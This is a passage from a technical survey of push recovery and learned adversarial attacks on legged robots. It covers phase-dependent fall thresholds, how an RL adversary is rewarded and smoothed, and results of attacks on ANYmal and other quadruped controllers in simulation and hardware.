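| Park and colleagues | 0.2 s | during the step | follows a recorded walk | success rate | late |
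| Park and colleagues | 0.2 s | during the step | follows a recorded walk | detour | early |
| Faraji and colleagues, step-by-step controller | up to a full step | from the next step on | fixed | error at touchdown | early |
| Faraji and colleagues, continuous controller | up to a full step | during the step | fixed | error at touchdown | early, with less overshoot |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Park and colleagues got both answers from the same figure and the same kind of push, depending on whether they measured falls or distance. Their detour result agrees with that of Faraji and colleagues because in both cases an early push leads to a large correction. A large correction indicates harm only if the walker has trouble making it. An early push typically leads to a big step that succeeds, while a late push requires a smaller step that the foot may not have time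 to make.

For the same reason, it matters whether a model limits how far the foot can move. The model of Faraji and colleagues has no such limit, so only the growth of the error counts. *Push recovery with stepping strategy based on time-projection control* (2018) applies a similar controller to a humanoid that steps in place, with a 15 cm limit on how far each footstep can move. The size of the correction in the current step depends on when the push arrives, and later steps correct the rest. Recovering from a strong push can take more than two steps, so a badly timed push makes the robot take extra steps even when it does not fall.

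A controller that fixes each landing spot at touchdown should be weakest against early pushes, even if it has a realistic reach. The error from an early push grows for the rest of the current step, when the controller cannot respond, and then through the next one. The error from a late push grows for a much shorter time before the controller accounts for it. Learned policies choose new joint targets about 50 times a second, so they are closer to the continuous controller and more likely to be weakest against late pushes.

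Step time also matters, because a robot that can land its foot early or late is less sensitive to when the push comes. In Dai and Ames's simulations, Cassie shortened both its flat-footed phase and its double support after a push, and they note that people do something similar. The two simulated people in the table are not entirely free to do this, because their policies receive a phase signal that marks their place in a recorded walk and are rewarded for matching that walk. They may therefore be weaker late in the step than a policy without a phase signal.

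Finally, a long push has no clear phase. Faraji and colleagues pushed a simulated Atlas humanoid for 0.5 s while it took two steps a second, so each push lasted a full step. The robot recovered from about 200 N·s forward or backward and 60 N·s sideways, but we can't tell from these totals whether it was easier to knock over during some part of the step. Finding a short vulnerable window requires pushes shorter than the window.

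### Contours for a humanoid with learned step timing

*Enhancing Model-Based Step Adaptation for Push Recovery through Reinforcement Learning* (Egle, Yan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a humanoid robot phase by phase. The simulated robot, Kangaroo, is a 40 kg biped walking forward at 0.3 m/s. A conventional planner computes its footsteps, and a learned policy adjusts three of the planner's settings: how fast the robot steps, how much of the time it spends on one foot, and where the next foot may land. The last setting rotates the permitted landing area around the standing foot by up to 90 degrees, so the robot can cross its legs.

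During training, the robot received a 0.1 s push of 200 to 400 N from any direction every 1.5 s. In testing, the pushes went up to 800 N, which would change the speed of a 40 kg body by 2 m/s. Egle and colleagues sorted the test pushes into four groups by timing, one for each half of double support and each half of single support. For each group, they fitted a smooth boundary between the pushes the robot survived and those that made it fall.

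The learned adjustments enlarged the range of recoverable pushes in all four groups and in every direction, compared with a planner that could also change its step timing, but only for the current phase and without crossing the legs. After a 450 N push to the left in one trial, the robot moved its right foot, then crossed its left foot over to the front right. It recovered in about 0.55 s and strayed less than half a meter from its path. All the boundaries of the recoverable range extended farther toward the back because the robot's forward motion cancels part of a backward push.

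The pendulum model predicts that adjustable timing makes the threshold more even through the step. These contours could test that prediction, but Egle and colleagues used them to compare the two controllers and did not rank the four phases or give a threshold for each. The method would also miss brief changes in the threshold, because each group covers half of a support phase and its smooth boundary averages over any variation within that half.

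### Which foot is on the ground

Sideways pushes are harder to survive when the swinging leg has to move toward the standing one. Khadiv and colleagues measured their sideways limits with pushes in this harder direction.

*Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a case that seems to show the opposite. A humanoid walking at only 0.1 m/s under a model-based controller withstood forward pushes of up to 245 N. It recovered from a 175 N push from left to right but tolerated less from right to left. The paper attributes the difference to which leg was supporting the robot when the push began. The robot was standing on its right foot, so a push to the left moved its body away from that foot, and it could recover only by taking a new step.

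Kumar's simulated man was also on his right foot, yet he resisted pushes to the right poorly. The size of the push relative to the robot's stance may explain this. A moderate push to the right carries the body toward the right foot, where the ankle can help hold it, but a stronger push carries it past the foot, and the left leg has to cross over. If so, the dangerous direction depends on the strength of the push as well as the phase, and a test that varies the timing but always pushes from the same side would miss some of the weak moments.

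### Quadrupeds and current learned policies

The largest phase-by-phase test on quadrupeds used a model-based controller. Chen and colleagues simulated 36,000 pushes of different sizes, directions and timings on a small quadruped as it trotted, bounded (moving its front legs together, then its hind legs) or paced (moving both legs on one side together). A trial succeeded if the robot's body never touched the ground and the robot was balanced 5 seconds after the push.

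They mapped successes and failures separately for each gait and timing. They also gave the trotting robot the same 2.8 m/s sideways kick at different moments and compared its recoveries. This is a clean design because an instantaneous kick has an exact phase, unlike a 0.2 s push. However, the kick is more than five times as strong as the largest in Unitree's training settings. The controller also follows a fixed gait schedule, so its weak moments may differ from those of a learned policy that can change its rhythm.

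No one appears to have published a test of this kind for a learned quadruped policy. The push tests in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use random timing to keep particular postures from biasing the result.

Fall thresholds for each part of the gait cycle also seem to be missing for recent humanoid policies that control the joints directly. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests a learned policy for the 35 kg Unitree G1 with 0.1 s pushes of 50 to 300 N from eight directions. The robot recovered every time at up to 100 N and in more than 68 percent of trials at 250 to 300 N. The paper counts a return to a stable stand as recovery and reports results by force, so they give no threshold for any part of the gait cycle.

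The simulated people of Kumar and Park are therefore the nearest substitute, but they differ from these robots in ways that could move the weak point in the step. Park's figure has no explicit joint torque limit, so it can swing a leg faster than real motors might allow. The ANYmal policy of Rudin and colleagues has no recorded walk to follow and can develop its own rhythm. In the pendulum model, a slower foot makes late pushes more dangerous, while a freely chosen landing time makes them less dangerous. The net effect on a real robot's threshold has not been measured.

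## How a learned adversary is built

Researchers can test many single kicks one by one, varying the size, direction and timing. Searching through forces that change at every control step is much harder. At 50 steps a second, one second of pushing forward, back and sideways is a sequence of 100 numbers, two for each step, and most sequences do the robot little harm. Shi and colleagues therefore used a learned adversary to search for harmful ones.

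### The frozen policy becomes part of the environment

The method starts from a trained locomotion policy with fixed weights. Shi and colleagues attacked two such policies on ANYmal. The blind policy was trained with code from Rudin and colleagues and walks without terrain measurements. The Miki policy, named after its lead researcher, takes terrain measurements as input, and a team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments.

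In the attack on the blind policy, each control step has four parts:

1. Both networks receive the same 48 numbers, which are the inputs that Rudin and colleagues used minus the terrain heights.
2. The locomotion policy outputs 12 new joint targets. The adversary outputs a horizontal force with a forward and a sideways component, each between −100 and 100 N.
3. The simulator applies the force to the robot's base while the joints pull toward their targets.
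4. The adversary receives its reward. If the robot has fallen, the episode ends.

The limit applies to each component separately, so a diagonal push can reach 141 N.

Because the locomotion policy is frozen, it responds to a given observation in the same way throughout the adversary's training. The adversary can therefore treat it like friction or gravity, as one more rule that determines what happens next. In symbols, the chance that a force F takes the robot from state s to state s′ is

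P_adv(s′ | s, F) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, F)

where π is the frozen policy, a its joint targets and P the simulator's physics. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, a problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and standard reinforcement learning applies to it. Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, the same algorithm that trains the walkers.

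In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this reduction to train simulated humanoids against fixed opponents in games such as sumo wrestling. They consider a fixed victim realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Their adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victims.

The adversary learns by running the robot many times and observing the results, so it does not need the policy's weights. Attacks that compute gradients through the victim's network, such as the one in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), do need them. However, the adversary of Shi and colleagues receives every joint angle 50 times a second, which a bystander with a pole could not measure. It is therefore more a testing tool than a model of a human attacker.

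In theory, a fixed policy also has a worst-case adversary. For attacks that falsify sensor readings, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied, the optimal adversary drives the policy's reward as low as the limits on the attack allow. A neural network trained for a finite time only approximates that adversary, and it also needs to know the full state. The Miki policy has a memory that is missing from the adversary's inputs, so the adversary must choose its attacks without knowing part of what determines the robot's response. The blind policy has no memory, which makes it the simpler target.

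### The reward

At each step, the adversary of Shi and colleagues receives

−1 (if the robot is still up) + c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ_j max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1)

The first term is the survival penalty, and the other three are auxiliary. The orientation term uses g_z, the vertical part of the gravity direction in the robot's own frame, which is −1 when the body is level and rises as it tips. The shaking term grows with the square of the body's roll and pitch rates, ω_x and ω_y. The torque term measures how far each joint's torque exceeds a soft limit. The listed weights for causing falls are 0.1 for orientation, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque.

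The survival penalty is smaller the sooner the robot falls, so the adversary learns to cause quick falls. If a reward loses 1 percent of its weight with each step into the future, as in the training of Wang and colleagues, the penalty totals 100 points if the robot never falls, 87 if it falls after four seconds, and 39 if it falls after one second.

However, this penalty alone gives little guidance at the start of training. An untrained adversary pushes more or less at random, the robot stays up, and the adversary loses one point per step whatever it does. The auxiliary terms score pushes that don't cause a fall by how much they disturb the robot. A push that tilts the body by 30 degrees raises g_z from −1 to −0.87, and one that sets the body rolling at 2 rad/s earns 0.2 points per step. The training algorithm can then reinforce the more disruptive pushes until one topples the robot.

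None of the terms penalizes the adversary for using force. It can therefore push at every step, and it needs to learn only the direction and strength of each push, not whether to push. Later designs add a penalty or constraint. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoids, gives its attack policy a limited budget and a penalty per attack, and *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* bounds the ratio between the harm to the robot and the force that causes it.

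### Which parts of the reward matter

Shi and colleagues trained further adversaries with parts of the reward changed or removed:

| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it converged | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | yes |
| Walking reward with its sign reversed | 320 | no |
| Without the survival penalty | 280 | no |
| Without the orientation and shaking terms | 650 | yes |
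| Without the torque term | 720 | yes |

The conventional reward for an adversary is the walking reward with its sign reversed. This can teach the adversary to make the robot walk badly while keeping it upright, because a fall ends the episode and the adversary then earns nothing more. If the disturbed robot's penalties for jerky motion, high torques and poor speed tracking exceed its rewards, the adversary gains reward for as long as the robot keeps stumbling.

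The same reasoning explains why removing the survival penalty fails. With the weights above, the adversary loses 0.1 points per step through the orientation term when the robot is level. It can more than offset that loss by keeping the body rocking at more than 1.4 rad/s, or one motor more than 2 percent over its soft limit. It then gains points on every further step, and a fall would end those gains. With the survival penalty, the adversary breaks even only at 4.7 rad/s or 22 percent, which is much harder to sustain while the robot is still standing.

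Zhang and colleagues trained adversaries on the negated reward of simulated robots whose task is to run forward. Earlier attacks had made these robots fail and stop moving. The trained adversaries made them run in the opposite direction, which earns less reward than standing still.

A reversed reward can still produce falls if the walker's own reward is simple enough. The robots in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* were rewarded for forward speed and penalized for torque, and the adversary received the exact negative of their reward. It altered their sensor readings instead of pushing them. On Unitree's Aliengo quadruped, falls rose from 0.46 to 1.42 per hundred control steps and forward speed dropped by 13 percent. The robot's average reward stayed positive even under attack, so the adversary lost points on every step until a fall stopped the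 loss. Whether a reversed reward leads to falls thus seems to depend on whether a badly disturbed robot's reward stays positive.

The ablation supports the survival penalty more strongly than the particular auxiliary terms. Removing either group roughly tripled the training time, but the adversary still succeeded. Gleave and colleagues used a similar algorithm with a reward given only at the end of each game, based on whether the adversary won or lost, and most of their adversaries learned to win. Shi and colleagues report only one convergence figure for each version of the reward, so part of the gap between 650 and 720 rounds could be due to chance.

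### Why the force flips between its limits

When Shi and colleagues trained the adversary with this reward alone, its output jumped back and forth between the largest allowed values, which control engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains this behavior with a classical result from optimal control, which applies to a push as follows.

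Let V be the score the adversary can expect from now on. A sideways force F acting for a short time Δt changes the body's sideways speed v by F·Δt/m, and so changes the expected score by about

(∂V/∂v) · F · Δt/m

This is linear in F, so the best force is the largest one allowed, in a direction set by the sign of the slope. For example, a force of 40 N is never better than both 100 N and −100 N. As the robot sways and recovers, the slope changes sign, and the best force jumps from one limit to the other.

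If the adversary's penalty grows in proportion to the size of the force, its best choice at each moment is full force one way, full force the other way, or no force, depending on whether the benefit of a push outweighs the penalty. Such an adversary would push in bursts and stay off in between. If the penalty grows with the square of the force, intermediate values become optimal as well. Seyde and colleagues also found that ordinary trained policies drift toward extreme actions on several simulated tasks, including a walker and a quadruped. When they allowed the policies only the two extreme values in each action, performance stayed about the same on most tasks.

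Shi and colleagues regard an attack that keeps flipping between positive and negative as unrealistic, although it made the robot fall in simulation. As evidence, they compared ANYmal's estimate of its own tilt with motion-capture measurements during a walk on flat ground. The errors reached almost 3 degrees but did not keep changing sign. This argument is weaker for pushes, since a collision with a door frame starts and stops abruptly. Still, a shove that changes from 100 N left to 100 N right several times a second is unlikely in practice.

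### The limit on the network's Lipschitz constant

The remedy is to limit how sharply the adversary's output can change when its input changes. A network f has Lipschitz constant c if, for any two inputs s₁ and s₂,

‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ c · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

A small c forces similar observations to produce similar forces. Computing the exact constant of a network is hard, but the product of the sizes of its weight matrices gives an upper limit, provided that the functions between the layers do not themselves amplify differences. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, measured the size of each matrix by its infinity norm, which means adding up the absolute values in every row and taking the largest sum. Shi and colleagues adopted this measure and subtracted a penalty from the adversary's objective:

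maximize: expected discounted reward − λ · ‖θ₁‖∞ · ‖θ₂‖∞ · …

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights of successive layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has three layers with norms of 4, 5 and 2. Their product is 40, so if no input changes by more than one unit, neither force component can change by more than 40 N. A full reversal from −100 to 100 N then requires at least one input to change by at least five units. If the network receives joint speeds in radians per second, a leg that goes from swinging backward at 2.5 rad/s to swinging forward at 2.5 rad/s is enough, but a small change in tilt is not. Without the penalty, training can raise the product to thousands, and a barely measurable change in the body's motion could reverse the force.

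A penalty on the weights applies everywhere, including in states the robot never visited in training, whereas a penalty on the jumps that occur during training can leave the network steep between the sampled states. Liu and colleagues, who wanted networks that morph smoothly between 3D shapes, tried penalizing the steepness at sample points. The network became smooth at those points, but all of the change moved into the gaps between them. However, the product is a loose upper limit on steepness, and a network may be much smoother than the product indicates.

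The Lipschitz penalty smooths the force with respect to the robot's state, not time. During a step, the joints move quickly and their speeds change abruptly at touchdown, so the force may also change quickly. A smooth adversary can still push at a particular phase, as long as the observations at that phase differ clearly from those a moment earlier or later.

For the Miki policy, Shi and colleagues also directly limited how fast each attacked quantity can change, to at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02 s control step. A force therefore takes 0.2 s to rise from zero to full strength and 0.4 s to reverse. The forces in this attack act on the feet and reach at most 15 N. While rising to 15 N, a force delivers about 1.7 N·s, slightly less than the 2 N·s that stopped the swinging foot in the trip example. But the adversary can start building up the force while the foot is still in stance, when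 15 N cannot move it, so that the full force is acting when the foot lifts off. This only works if the adversary can tell from its inputs when the foot will lift.

Both restrictions make short, sharp attacks harder. If a policy has a vulnerable window of 0.05 s, a flipping adversary could concentrate its force there, while one with a limited rate of change would have to spread its push over several times that length. The restrictions make the attacks more realistic, but also a weaker test for short windows.

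### How timing can be learned without being asked for

Nothing in the reward refers to the gait cycle. The adversary can still learn to time its pushes, because its inputs reveal the phase. In steady walking, each joint goes back and forth once per cycle, and its position and speed together show where it is. If a thigh joint swings roughly like a sine wave with angular frequency Ω, and q is its angle from the midpoint and v its speed, then

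phase = atan2(Ω q, v)

If a thigh swings 0.3 rad to either side of its midpoint in a 0.5 s cycle, it is at 30 degrees of its cycle when it is 0.15 rad ahead of the midpoint and moving forward at 3.3 rad/s. At the same angle but moving backward at the same speed, it is at 150 degrees. One observation of the thigh's angle and velocity is enough to tell these phases apart, and the adversary observes 12 joints at once.

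The adversary's inputs also indicate which legs carry weight, because they include each knee's target and actual angles. A knee that supports the body has to hold a steady gap between the two, while a knee in the air usually does not.

State-estimation research confirms that joint readings contain this information. *Legged Robot State Estimation using Invariant Kalman Filtering and Learned Contact Events* (2021) uses a network to classify which feet are on the ground, out of 16 possible combinations, from joint-encoder and inertial-sensor readings. *Proprioceptive Invariant Robot State Estimation* (2023) uses a similar network in place of foot sensors, which some low-cost robots lack, and runs it 830 times a second on a small onboard computer.

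The Miki policy adjusts a central pattern generator, a set of internal rhythms that drive the legs, as the robot walks. Its input includes the state of these rhythms, as well as joint positions and speeds from several earlier time steps. The adversary receives the same input, so it gets the gait phase as an explicit signal and does not have to infer it.

Training can then make the force depend on the phase without anyone designing it to. In the pendulum model, the example robot falls if a 100 N push lasting 0.05 s (an impulse of 5 N·s) comes 0.3 s into a 0.4 s step, but survives the same push at 0.2 s. Early in training, the adversary pushes at random moments, and pushes late in the step are more likely to cause falls. Over many rounds, the training algorithm reinforces those pushes in the states where they occurred.

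Timing could arise this way, but the experiments of Shi and colleagues do not establish that it did. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites their work as showing that attackers can systematically exploit weaknesses tied to the gait phase, but the original paper does not sort its attacks or falls by phase.

A force that depends on the state can outperform a random one in other ways. An adversary could always push in the direction the body is already drifting, which adds energy to the motion at every moment and requires only the body's velocity. It could also push steadily until the robot leans against the force, then reverse the force so that it pushes in the direction of the lean. Because the body sways in rhythm with the steps, a force that follows the drift would also alternate with the gait. A plot of force against gait phase could therefore show a clear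 pattern even if the robot had no vulnerable window.

An adversary may not always need detailed knowledge of the legs. Shi and colleagues trained one without joint readings, and let it change its output only five times a second, to compare it with human players who used joysticks to attack the blind policy in a simulator. This adversary still made the robot fall. Each of its forces lasted 0.2 s, a large part of a typical trotting step. However, it could also alter the robot's sideways and turning commands, and the body's sway may have partly revealed the gait phase, so the experiment does not show how much timing contributed.

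### One strategy per run

Each of Shi and colleagues' training runs converged on one way of making the robot fail. This commonly happens in reinforcement learning because the algorithm keeps reinforcing whatever already works. Once pushes to the left succeed reliably, exploring pushes to the right adds little reward, even if they would work as well.

One way to find more weaknesses is to train several adversaries from different random starting weights. They may learn different strategies, but this gives no control over which ones. Changing the reward weights gives some control. Trained with only the survival penalty, an adversary that altered the robot's commands and tilt readings made the base hit one of the front legs. With the torque weight raised to 20 and the other two auxiliary terms removed, it overloaded a knee motor, with the robot landing on a single foot.

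None of these adjustments targets a particular part of the gait cycle. If a policy were weak both just before touchdown and early in stance, the adversary might find only one of these weaknesses in a single run, and a record of its pushes would make the other phase look safe. An adversary therefore can't replace a test that applies the same kick at every phase, as Chen and colleagues did with their trotting quadruped, although it can find sequences of pushes that such a test would never include.

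### What a failed attack means, and what counts as small

A successful attack shows that the robot has a weakness, because anyone can replay the forces that made it fall. A failed attack is hard to interpret, because the robot's policy may be safe within the limits, or the adversary's training may have stopped too early, used a poor reward or settled on a bad strategy. In the ablation, for example, the same robot withstood the adversaries trained with a reversed reward or no survival penalty but fell to the others.

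Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. Gleave and colleagues say the same of theirs, and note that methods with formal guarantees only work in simple environments where the disturbance has few dimensions. After Gleave and colleagues trained a victim to withstand one adversary, a new adversary found another way to beat it. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the Miki policy and then failed to train an adversary that could topple it, which is evidence that the policy improved but does not rule out an attack that their search missed.

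A result also depends on the limits researchers set for the adversary. Shi and colleagues based theirs on experience with robots in the field, and note that a 10,000 N attack on a 50 kg robot would reveal nothing useful. Within these limits, "small" refers to the force at any one moment. Pushing a 50 kg robot in one direction at 100 N for half a second delivers as much impulse as the largest velocity kick that Rudin and colleagues apply along one axis. So an attack can stay well inside the range of forces seen in training and still deliver more impulse than any single training push.

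The limits also determine which attacks fail. Forces of up to 15 N on the feet did not topple a robot running the Miki policy by themselves, but they contributed to falls when combined with false tilt readings or altered commands. A push-only adversary with a higher limit might have succeeded.

Shi and colleagues trained some adversaries with a randomly varying force limit, which was included in the adversary's inputs, so that the results would depend less on a single choice of limit. They then lowered the limit for each trained adversary until the robot stayed up, which gave the smallest limit at which that adversary could still cause a fall. This is an upper estimate of the force limit needed, because a better adversary might succeed with a smaller one. It also differs from the fall threshold for a single push in one direction at one moment, because the adversary can combine many pushes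 and choose each one in response to what the robot has just done.

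## Attacks on quadruped policies

Shi and colleagues attacked two locomotion policies on ANYmal. Body pushes alone toppled the blind policy. The Miki policy, which a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, fell only when the adversary combined at least two kinds of small disturbance. The researchers did not report the gait phase of either attack, so their results show that an adversary can cause falls but not how much its timing mattered.

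### Pushing the blind policy

In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while forces of up to 100 N on each axis acted on its base. The forces could point forward, backward or to one side. Within these limits, Shi and colleagues compared the learned adversary with four random push tests adapted from earlier papers:

| Test | Force on the base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push | one random force that stays the same | no falls |
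| Repeated random pushes | a random force every 2 s | no falls |
| Repeated maximum pushes | the largest allowed force every 2 s, in a random direction | no falls |
| Impact | a random force for 0.2 s | no falls |
| Learned adversary | a new force every 0.02 s, chosen from the robot's state | a fall every time |

The random tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, so an engineer who relied on them would have concluded that 100 N pushes could not topple this robot.

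The adversary's maximum force was no higher than the tests'. It could not push the robot left and then right, because the sideways force pointed only one way, but it could push steadily and then let go. A 50 kg robot with its center of mass 0.5 m above the ground can balance a steady 100 N push by leaning into it, shifting its center of mass about 10 cm. When the push stops, this lean accelerates the body at about 2 m/s² until the robot repositions its feet.

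The repeated pushes changed the force abruptly every 2 s, so they probably created the same situation many times, and the robot always recovered. A single abrupt change was therefore either not enough to cause a failure or dangerous only at moments that the tests rarely hit. The adversary may have applied several changes in sequence, timed them well, or both.

The random tests also changed the force much less often than the adversary did. A trotting robot goes through about four gait cycles in 2 s, and the adversary can change its force 100 times in that period. Shi and colleagues report no random test that changed the force this quickly, so part of the adversary's success may come simply from varying the force within a step. A random force that changed as often as the adversary's, 50 times a second, would still be a weak test because its pushes would mostly cancel out. Over 0.2 s they would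 typically add up to less than 4 N·s along one axis, compared with 20 N·s for a steady push at full force. A fairer random test would hold each force for a fraction of a step.

### One hundred human attackers

Shi and colleagues also asked whether people could find the weakness. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the blind policy in a simulator, and gave each five minutes after they had learned the controls. The volunteers could push the base by joystick with up to 100 N on each axis, and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s.

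Only three of the 100 made the robot fall. For comparison, the researchers used their restricted adversary, which had no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll rate during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

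The volunteers who succeeded took three to eight times as long as the adversary, and the falls they caused were gentler. At 5 rad/s, a robot rolls from level onto its side in about 0.3 s, roughly the time of one step, so it has little chance to catch itself.

The adversary had advantages over the human attackers. It had a whole training run to practice in, and it received exact values for the body's speed and tilt. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is half a cycle of a trot at two cycles per second, so a person has to anticipate the rhythm to hit a chosen moment in the step. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled and patient human attacker could do. It is stronger evidence against relying on manual testing, since only three people succeeded in more than eight hours of attacks by people who know robots.

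The blind policy was probably also easy to attack, because Shi and colleagues describe it as trained without randomized perturbations, although Rudin and colleagues' original training code includes random kicks. Its falls are therefore weak evidence about policies trained with pushes.

### A policy trained on random forces

The relevant victim policy for that question was trained under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It resembled the blind policy but also received terrain measurements. An adversary with the same 100 N limit toppled it too.

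To compare policies, Shi and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each one and found the smallest force limit at which that adversary could topple the robot on several kinds of terrain. This limit was higher for the policy trained with random forces than for the one trained without them, and highest for a third version, which they fine-tuned on the adversary's attacks. Some of the difference could come from one adversary having learned better than another.

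Their explanation is that random forces, drawn independently of what the robot is doing, rarely line up into a dangerous sequence. The adversary from the human challenge, applying five forces a second, toppled the blind policy in 1.38 s, or after about seven forces. If each of the seven had to point into the right quarter of all directions, random forces would produce the sequence roughly once in 4⁷, or 16,384, attempts. It would come up occasionally in a long training run, but harmless sequences would outnumber it by thousands to one, and the policy learns from the average. The real odds could be much better or worse, because many different sequences may work.

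In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately created a weakness by training a version of the blind policy with random forces that always pointed within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight back. As expected, push tests showed that this version was weak against sideways pushes. The adversary had no information about the gap in training, but it found the weakness and toppled the robot with pushes to one side.

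The gap planted by Shi and colleagues is a useful check on the method because they knew the right answer beforehand. Their gap concerned only direction, but the same design could test timing. Researchers could leave out all pushes during, say, the last fifth of swing and see whether the adversary concentrates its force there.

### The DARPA Subterranean policy

The Miki policy had far more training and information than the blind one, and it rarely failed in the field. Its adversary could change three things, each within narrow limits:

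- the velocity commands, by up to 0.5 m/s forward, backward or sideways and 0.5 rad/s in turning;
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw;
- forces on the feet of up to 15 N, which stand in for stumbles and slips.

Shi and colleagues trained an adversary for every combination:

| What the adversary controlled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Commands only | no |
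| Orientation errors only | no |
| Foot forces only | no |
| Commands and orientation errors | yes |
| Commands and foot forces | yes |
| Orientation errors and foot forces | yes |
| All three | yes |

Small forces alone were therefore not enough to topple this policy, but commands and orientation errors toppled it without any force. The adversary could not push the base, so the results do not show how the Miki policy would cope with the 100 N pushes that toppled the blind policy. The two attacks are too different to show which policy is more robust.

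Such small changes to the command add up. The adversary could change it by 0.05 m/s in each 0.02 s control step, which is an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². To follow the command exactly, a 50 kg robot would have to push against the ground with a horizontal force of 125 N, so the robot itself supplies the push.

The robot cannot correct for an orientation error as it would for a push, because the policy's own input is wrong. If the mass is 0.5 m above the ground, an error of 3 degrees shifts its estimated position relative to the feet by 2.6 cm. In the pendulum model, a 2.6 cm error in the capture point is equivalent to a push of about 6 N·s on a 50 kg robot. Both figures are rough, since the policy may follow commands slowly and has other readings that partly compensate for a false tilt.

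Shi and colleagues argue that combined attacks are also more realistic, because well-developed controllers usually fail from several causes at once. For example, they note that orientation errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot, so a push in the field may also cause an error in the robot's measured tilt. A random push test in simulation that applies only the force omits this error, unless the simulated sensors become less accurate under the push, as real ones do.

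The adversary also used the surroundings when its inputs included terrain measurements. On stairs, it turned the robot toward an edge before making it fall there, while on flat ground it attacked directly. This is evidence that a learned adversary can prepare a fall over several steps. A test that applies one push to a robot in steady walking cannot find such a sequence.

### The attack on a real robot

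Shi and colleagues repeated one attack on a real ANYmal running the Miki policy on flat ground. They let the adversary control only the commands and the orientation errors, leaving out forces because they could not reproduce them accurately on hardware.

With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality. To protect the hardware, the researchers stopped the real robot before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both settings.

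The agreement between simulation and hardware is good evidence that the weakness is not an artifact of the simulator. The 2-degree result is less reliable as a safety margin because the researchers scaled down an attack learned with a 3-degree limit. An adversary trained with a 2-degree limit might have found a different attack.

An orientation error of 3 degrees is close to the largest that Shi and colleagues measured during an ordinary indoor walk, and they conclude that the risk of such failures in normal operation is not negligible. However, the adversary chose its errors based on the robot's state and changed the commands at the same time, whereas natural errors are not chosen to make the robot fall. The experiment therefore shows that errors of a realistic size can make the robot fall, but not how often they would.

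The claim that a learned adversary can topple a quadruped with modest forces on its body is based on simulation, with no corresponding hardware result for pushes.

### A controller without a learned policy

Model predictive control (MPC) uses no neural network. The controller repeatedly calculates the ground forces that would keep a simplified model of the robot on course for the next fraction of a second, and applies only the start of each plan. Shi and colleagues attacked an open-source MPC controller, which other researchers had adapted from one for the Mini Cheetah, on a simulated Unitree A1, a small quadruped. The adversary had the same limits and reward as for the Miki policy, and it made the A1 fall too.

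The weakness is therefore not limited to neural networks. But the adversary again controlled only commands and orientation errors, and the experiment covered one controller in simulation, so it does not show that small, well-chosen pushes can make a model-based controller fail. The closest evidence on pushes comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested single kicks phase by phase without an adversary.

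### Attacks on joints and sensor readings

In an earlier attack, described in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo (2022) disturbed the motor torque signals of two simulated walkers, a four-legged "Ant" and a humanoid. The attack needed no access to the walkers' networks. Otomo tried three ways of searching for the most harmful torques. The best was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and combines the successful ones. The Ant was vulnerable, but the humanoid was robust. Shi and colleagues point out that the Ant is a highly simplified model, that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice, and that the work includes no real robot.

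Several later attacks falsify what the policy senses. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports falls per hundred control steps for two simulated quadrupeds that run at almost 4 m/s:

| Attack on the sensor readings | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.025 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.029 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Learned, state-dependent attack | 1.42 | 0.75 |

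Within the same limits, random noise barely changed the number of falls, while the learned attack tripled it on Aliengo and increased it 30-fold on ANYmal. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied forces to the blind policy, as the robot looked safe under random disturbances but not under chosen ones of the same size.

The victim policies were much weaker, however. At 100 control steps a second, without an attack, the Aliengo fell about once every 2.2 seconds of running and the ANYmal once every 40 seconds. The attack also alters joint readings, which Shi and colleagues did not alter because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

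Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, describe a related method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*. It identifies the readings that matter most to the policy's decisions and concentrates most of its allowed perturbation on them. They report that it causes more falls and slows the robot more than earlier attacks. Neither method applies a force to the robot, so the results replicate the general finding about learned attacks but don't test the finding about pushes.

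### Forces on hardware and searches over terrain

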